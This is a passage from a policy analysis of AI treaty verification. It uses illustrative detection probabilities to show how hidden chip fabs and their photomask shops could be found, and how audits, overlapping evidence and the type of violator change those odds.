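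Raising the chance of detection by 12 percentage points may be enough to change a state's decision. Listner and colleagues model a state that weighs the value of success against the penalty for being caught. Suppose success is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.5. With a 0.6 chance of detection, a violation has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the state expects to gain from it. At 0.72, the expected value is 0.28 − 0.36 = −0.08, so the state expects a loss.

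The average detection probability of 0.63 could mislead a verifier, because no state would face it. A state that knows it has another source of masks faces a 0.6 chance of detection and goes ahead, while a state that knows it has none faces 0.72 and is deterred. The need to build a mask shop therefore deters a state only if other checks have already cut off its other sources of masks.

### How checks on existing mask makers change the odds

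The next table covers 100 hypothetical hidden fabs. Without checks on existing mask makers, 45 of the fabs get their masks from one. With checks, the operators of 30 of those 45 decide this is too risky. Half of them build a separate mask shop, and the other half build one inside the fab. The table assumes a 20% chance that purchases and staff would reveal a shop inside the fab, and a 50% chance that an audit would catch an existing maker secretly supplying masks.

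| Source of masks | Fabs without checks | Fabs with checks | Chance of detection without checks | Chance of detection with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate secret shop | 25 | 40 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Secret shop inside the fab | 15 | 30 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Existing mask maker | 45 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Old masks or no masks | 15 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The share of hidden fabs with a separate mask shop rises from one in four to two in five, which accounts for less than a third of the six-point gain in detection. Half of the gain comes from the 15 fabs that still use an existing maker and now risk an audit, and the rest comes from the extra shops inside fabs. Audits would therefore be worth having even if they never led anyone to build a separate shop.

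The table may understate the verifier's difficulty, because a state that saw an agreement coming could switch to stockpiling masks and raise the number of fabs in that row above 15. Negotiators could limit this by recording mask production as soon as talks became serious, before the treaty took effect.

### When the searches are not independent

The combined chance of 0.72 is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the verifier would be equally likely to find the mask shop whether or not it found the fab. A state that had hidden its fab well would probably use the same security service, builders and front companies to hide its shop. If the chance of finding the shop after missing the fab were only 0.1, the combined figure would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. If it were zero, the combined figure would be 0.6, the same as without the shop.

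The verifier's sources may also overlap. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, tips from intelligence agencies were the main reason international inspectors investigated undeclared nuclear sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran. If inspectors relied on the same few agencies to find both a hidden fab and its mask shop, they could easily miss both for the same reason.

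Shared suppliers and staff would make the searches for the fab and the mask shop less independent. If one clean-room contractor worked on both sites, inspectors could learn of both from a single leak, or of neither if the contractor kept quiet. But once they had found either site, the contractor's records or an engineer's travel could lead them to the other. This matters because a verifier who found only the mask shop would still have to find the fab.

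Verifiers can reduce the overlap by using different evidence to search for each site. Makers of mask writers could supply evidence about the mask shop, while satellite images and power records would be better for the fab. Baker and colleagues recommend six "largely independent" layers of verification for AI, but three of them (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) depend on people, and an engineer who knew about both sites would count as only one source. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, likewise recommends combining imperfect tools so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses.

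### Three kinds of violator

The argument is much stronger for some violators than for others. The figures below are again illustrative and count only the fab and a separate mask shop, not audits of existing mask makers.

| Violator | Chance of finding the fab | Chance of finding a separate shop | Share that would build one | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with a captive shop and several fabs | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10% | 0.61 |
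| State that buys all its masks abroad | 0.6 | 0.3 | 60% | 0.67 |
| Company acting without its government | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.82 |

A state with a captive shop and several fabs, such as China or the United States, would seldom need a second mask shop, because its existing one already has the machines, the staff and the right corrections for its processes. If it did build one, the purchases would be hard to tell from those of its legitimate mask industry. The verifier should therefore expect almost nothing from the second-facility argument and concentrate on counting plates at the known shop. If that count caught half of all diversions, a hidden fab that relied on the known shop would face a 0.8 chance of detection, compared with 0.72 if it used a separate shop.

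The argument works best for a state that buys all its masks abroad, because every advanced mask it uses comes from a company that answers to another government. Its first order for a mask writer would stand out, and it would have few engineers who knew how to run one. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should keep the chip supply chain concentrated, or at a minimum let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to comply with future verification. For masks, this would mean settling inspection rights before a country's first mask writer arrives.

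The argument would fail if a friendly state with a capable mask shop supplied the masks. A mask set is small enough to ship as ordinary freight, or in diplomatic bags if split up. Customs checks in the buying country would be a poor defence, so the best check would again be to count plates at the supplier. The verifier's confidence in a state without mask makers therefore depends partly on how well inspectors can monitor the states that have them.

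A company acting without its government has fewer ways to protect a secret than a state does. It cannot order a mask maker to falsify its books or refuse entry to the police, and its own government would be looking for it. Scher and colleagues list powers that governments could use to find hidden AI chips, including compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians and criminal investigations. The same powers would work on a fab or a mask shop, which is why the table gives higher chances of finding both in this case.

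The main risk is a large chipmaker with its own mask shop, because a few managers could arrange for the shop to supply an undeclared production line. They would need help from many employees, any of whom could report them to a government that wanted to know. Most companies would find it easier to get finished chips than to build a fab. Huawei reportedly did this through shell companies, although nobody has shown whether the Chinese government knew. There are also many chips to draw on. The research group Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, according to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten.

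A verifier who suspected a company would also have to judge whether its government was involved. The best test would be how the government responded to a specific lead, such as an unmatched mask order or a mask writer missing from its registered address. A government that opened the site and handed over the company's records within days would be acting like a partner. If it delayed or claimed a security exemption, the verifier should switch from the odds for a company to those for a state.
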